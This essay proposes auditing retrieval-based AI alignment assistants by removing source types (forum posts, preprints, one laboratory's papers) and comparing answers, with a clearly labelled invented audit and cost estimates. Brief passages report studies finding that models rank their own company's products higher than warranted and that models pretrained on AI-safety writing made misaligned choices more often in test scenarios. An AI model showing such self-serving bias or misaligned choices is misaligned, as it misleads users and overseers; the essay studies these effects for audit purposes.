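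Nobody appears to have published a source ablation of an alignment assistant. *Introducing AlignmentSearch* describes a plan to use user ratings to compare prompts, not collections. When markov announced the AISafety.info chatbot, the post invited users to suggest sources to remove but reported no test of what removing one would do. Such a test would be fairly easy, because every document in the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* has a source label and a single line of code loads just one source.

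### Choosing the questions and the pool

An auditor could begin with about 40 contested questions, such as whether current safety tests would catch a deceptive model, or what a newcomer to the field should work on. Questions with obvious answers are of little use. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) tested whether giving an AI agent a file on a well-known expert's thinking would improve its engineering work. The agent found 94% to 97% of the planted problems with or without the file, so the test had almost no room to show a benefit.

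A panel of people with differing views then agrees on a candidate pool. It might include a theorist who writes on the forums, an engineer from an AI company, an academic who studies present harms, and someone who doubts that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Each member nominates documents, and the whole panel judges their relevance without seeing authors or venues. The panel could start with *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose reference list includes work on catastrophic risks from superintelligent agents and on the values encoded in machine-learning research.

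Before seeing any answers, the panel also lists the findings and objections that a good answer to each question should mention. Members can agree that an objection is important without accepting it. The list gives the audit a fixed standard of quality, which a count of changed answers does not provide.

The auditor next merges restatements, so that each study or argument counts only once. The MuninAI assistant does part of this automatically, matching a preprint to its journal version by identifier and title. *LaunderBench* (2026) tests whether research agents notice when several pages depend on one weak source. An auditor could use its labels, which record whether an answer states the claim as fact, hedges it, identifies the weak source, debunks the claim or leaves it out.

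With the pool fixed, the auditor can calculate coverage for each type of source, as Al Kalbani and colleagues did for groups of weather articles. A second measure is the effective number of source types, where each s is one type's share of the works that the assistant used:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The inverse of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures how evenly the assistant uses the source types. Shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give 1 / (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or about 2.2, while three equal shares would give 3 and a single type would give 1. The index doesn't show which type dominates, so 60% forum posts and 60% journal articles can give the same result. It is most useful when compared with the same measure for the pool.

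### Removing sources and asking again

The auditor removes all forum posts from the collection, asks the questions again, and restores the posts. The auditor then repeats these steps for preprints and for one laboratory's papers. Each removal should include every copy of a work, or the assistant may find the same text on another site.

For each removal, the auditor also makes a control version by removing an equal number of random works while keeping the mix of source types the same. The control shows how much answers change just because the collection is smaller. Several random draws are better than one, because a single draw might remove a crucial paper. The random works should also be similar in length to those in the original removal, because long papers supply more passages than short posts.

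If an auditor removes a laboratory's papers and the assistant runs on that laboratory's model, the auditor should repeat the test with another company's model. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) found that models rank their own company's products an average of 0.2 places higher than benchmark results would justify.

Two answers per question are the minimum for measuring randomness, but contested questions need more. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models without web access how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. For a single answer, the reliability was 0.54. This means that 54% of the variation in estimates came from lasting differences between models and their settings, and the rest from chance. The reliability of an average of k answers is

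R(k) = k × R(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × R(1))

Two answers give 0.70 and five give 0.85, which matches Kauk's measurement for five. Further repeats add less, and ten answers would give 0.92.

The auditor records the assistant's answers, priorities and confidence for each version of the collection. Judges who don't know which version produced each answer decide whether the answers mean the same thing. For priorities, the assistant ranks the five most important problems or papers, and the auditor counts how many stay on the list from one version to the next. For confidence, the assistant gives the probability that its answer is right.

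Several models from different companies should judge the answers. When Kassis asked four models which answers sounded more like a particular expert, two preferred answers based on a stereotype and two showed no preference. The judges agreed much more when they had an answer key, which is another reason for the panel to write its list of points in advance.

Consistent answers are a poor measure of confidence, because an assistant that keeps retrieving the same bad evidence will keep giving the same wrong answer. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, asked systems the same questions five times. In 59% of the errors made with ordinary dense retrieval, all five answers agreed.

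An audit should also record refusals to answer separately, because a version of the collection that makes an assistant more cautious isn't necessarily better. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models performed when searching a current copy of Wikipedia, a 2018 copy, a noisy collection of web text and the live web. Models were second best at recognising unanswerable questions when they searched the noisy text, perhaps because its results were so clearly unhelpful.

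Every version should also use the same ranking method. Xiao and colleagues' correction would help separate any effect of search order from the effect of the documents themselves.

### An invented audit and its verdict

Suppose the pool contains 200 works: 80 forum posts, 80 preprints and 40 journal articles. Across 40 questions, the assistant opens 60 of the posts, 30 of the preprints and 10 of the journal articles. Its coverage is 75% for posts, 38% for preprints and 25% for journal articles. The effective number of source types is 2.2 among the works it opened, compared with 2.8 in the pool. The assistant favours forum posts, but we can't tell from these figures whether that harms its answers.

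The auditor therefore runs the removals. One laboratory published 20 of the works, and the collection also contains 20 restatements of works in the pool. The second column of the table shows how much more the answers changed than with the full collection, and the third shows how many of the five priorities stayed the same. Even with the full collection, only 4.7 of the five stay the same on average from one run to the next.

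| Collection | Excess change in answers (points) | Priorities kept, out of five | Panel's points covered | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 4.7 | 60% | 80% |
| Without 80 forum posts | 24 | 2.4 | 66% | 73% |
| Without 80 preprints | 20 | 3.6 | 45% | 79% |
| Without 80 random works | 8 | 4.3 | 57% | 79% |
| Without one laboratory's 20 papers | 3 | 4.6 | 59% | 80% |
| Without 20 restatements | 2 | 4.7 | 60% | 71% |
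| Without 20 random works | 2 | 4.7 | 59% | 80% |

Removing the forum posts changes the answers by 16 points more than removing random works, and fewer than half of the assistant's priorities remain. Yet the answers cover slightly more of the panel's points on average. Coverage falls from 72% to 42% on the 10 questions about theory but rises from 56% to 74% on the other 30.

The assistant's reliance on forums is justified for theory questions, because its answers get much worse without them. For the other questions, the result shows that this reliance narrowed the answers harmfully. The collection already held documents with important findings and objections, but forum posts had crowded them out, and users had no way to know.

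Reliance on preprints also looks justified. Without them, the answers cover only 45% of the panel's points, compared with 57% after a random removal of the same size. Removing the preprints eliminates a quarter of the points the answers used to cover, but the assistant's confidence barely falls, so a user would get no warning that important evidence was missing.

The assistant had also been treating repetition as support, which inflated its confidence. Removing the restatements takes away no evidence and hardly changes its answers, but its confidence falls by 9 points.

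The laboratory's papers have about the same effect as random works, so the audit finds no sign that the assistant depends on them unduly. It can't rule out a small effect, though. Ning and Li's estimate from 400 questions had a margin of error of about 3 points either way, and with 40 questions the margin would be about 10 points. The 16-point effect of the forums is probably real, but the 1-point difference for the laboratory could easily be due to chance.

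This assistant needs a broader selection of sources on questions outside theory and a better way of setting its confidence. Deleting the forums would be a mistake, but the developer could reserve some search results for preprints and journal articles on those questions, merge restatements before the model reads them, and run the audit again.

### Who chooses the pool

A panel can be as one-sided as the collection it is supposed to check. Including people who disagree helps, but the organiser still decides which disagreements to represent. The auditor can check for this by repeating the analysis with each member's own choice of documents and points. If the forums crowd out important work by both the sceptic's standards and the theorist's, the choice of panel matters little. If the verdict differs between members, the auditor should report the difference instead of averaging the results.

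The panel may also miss relevant documents, so works that only the assistant found should go through the same relevance check and join the pool if they pass. Otherwise, the audit would count a relevant work as a stray source.

For some questions, no panel can give a right answer. When AI researchers answered the extinction question that Kauk later put to the models, the middle 90% of their estimates ranged from 0% to 70%. For such questions, an audit should check whether the assistant explains the main arguments and reports how much experts disagree, rather than whether its figure matches the panel's average.

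### Whether balance would promote weak work

In the invented audit, the assistant's fault is that it missed specific points, not that its effective number was below 3. An audit like this could still push developers to give every type of source an equal share, and so promote weak papers over strong posts, but that would misuse the effective number.

Reserved places in the search results don't have to promote weak work. The MuninAI assistant reserves four places for open-access papers and three for web pages, but only documents that reach a minimum relevance score can fill them. If few good papers qualify, the assistant reports that the evidence is thin. A weak paper on the right subject could still get in, because the score measures relevance rather than quality.

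The type of source is also an unreliable guide to quality. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) checked whether papers on computer simulations of materials reported all the settings needed to repeat the work. Ten of 17 preprints did, compared with 9 of 40 journal articles. The sample is small and comes from one field, but the result is a good reason not to assume that replacing preprints with journal articles would improve an assistant's answers.

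### What an audit would cost

The hypothetical audit uses 15 versions of the collection: the full collection, four with material removed, and ten controls, with five random draws for each of two sizes. Asking 40 questions five times with each version produces 3,000 answers. With web access switched off, the MuninAI assistant took an average of 54 to 96 seconds per question on two Qwen models. At that speed, one server would finish in 45 to 80 hours.

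People's time would cost more. If two people each spend ten minutes on each of 600 candidate documents, building the pool takes 200 hours, not counting the time needed to write the list of points and check the judges' decisions. A small developer could start with 20 questions, one removal and one control, which would need only 300 answers. That could detect a large effect like the one in the example, but not a subtle one.

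Outside auditors can't remove documents from the index that a commercial assistant searches. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that current commercial systems return only a summary and links, without a full record of the search. An auditor could still ask each question several times and count the types of source in the links, but would not see what the assistant had read and left out. The paper recommends testing all agents on the same isolated collection. Auditors could remove documents from such a collection, though the results might not apply to the product people use.

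### What removal cannot reach

Removing documents from a corpus does not remove what the model learned from them in training. In Kauk's test, where models had no web access, their estimates of the risk averaged 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the average probably reflects the training data, including published surveys of experts, and the way developers aligned the models. Suppose an assistant also gives an estimate of 10%, and the estimate stays the same after an auditor removes every forum post from the corpus. The forum posts may never have influenced the estimate, or the model may have learned it from them in training.

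Asking every question with retrieval switched off helps show which answers come from the model's training. An answer probably does if it stays the same with no documents, with all of them and after every removal. But retrieved documents can override what the model learned in training. Ning and Li's larger index reversed the model's answer on 40 questions, and on 29 of these the model also gave a consistent answer without search. That answer matched only the small-index answer on 11 questions, only the large-index answer on 10, and neither on 8.

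Testing the training data itself requires training new models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on ordinary text with one trained on the same text after most writing about AI had been removed. Both had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In test scenarios built from articles on AI safety, the first model made misaligned choices 45% of the time and the second 31%. This shows that writing about AI can affect a model's behaviour, but the study did not test how the models judged research. Each training run also took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips.

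An experiment that takes less compute might be possible. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of training on stories about well-behaved AI systems by adding them only in the last 10% of training. An auditor with an open model could add forum posts to one copy late in training and journal articles to another, then compare their answers without retrieval. This would show the effect of extra exposure, but it could not undo what the model had already learned from the forums.
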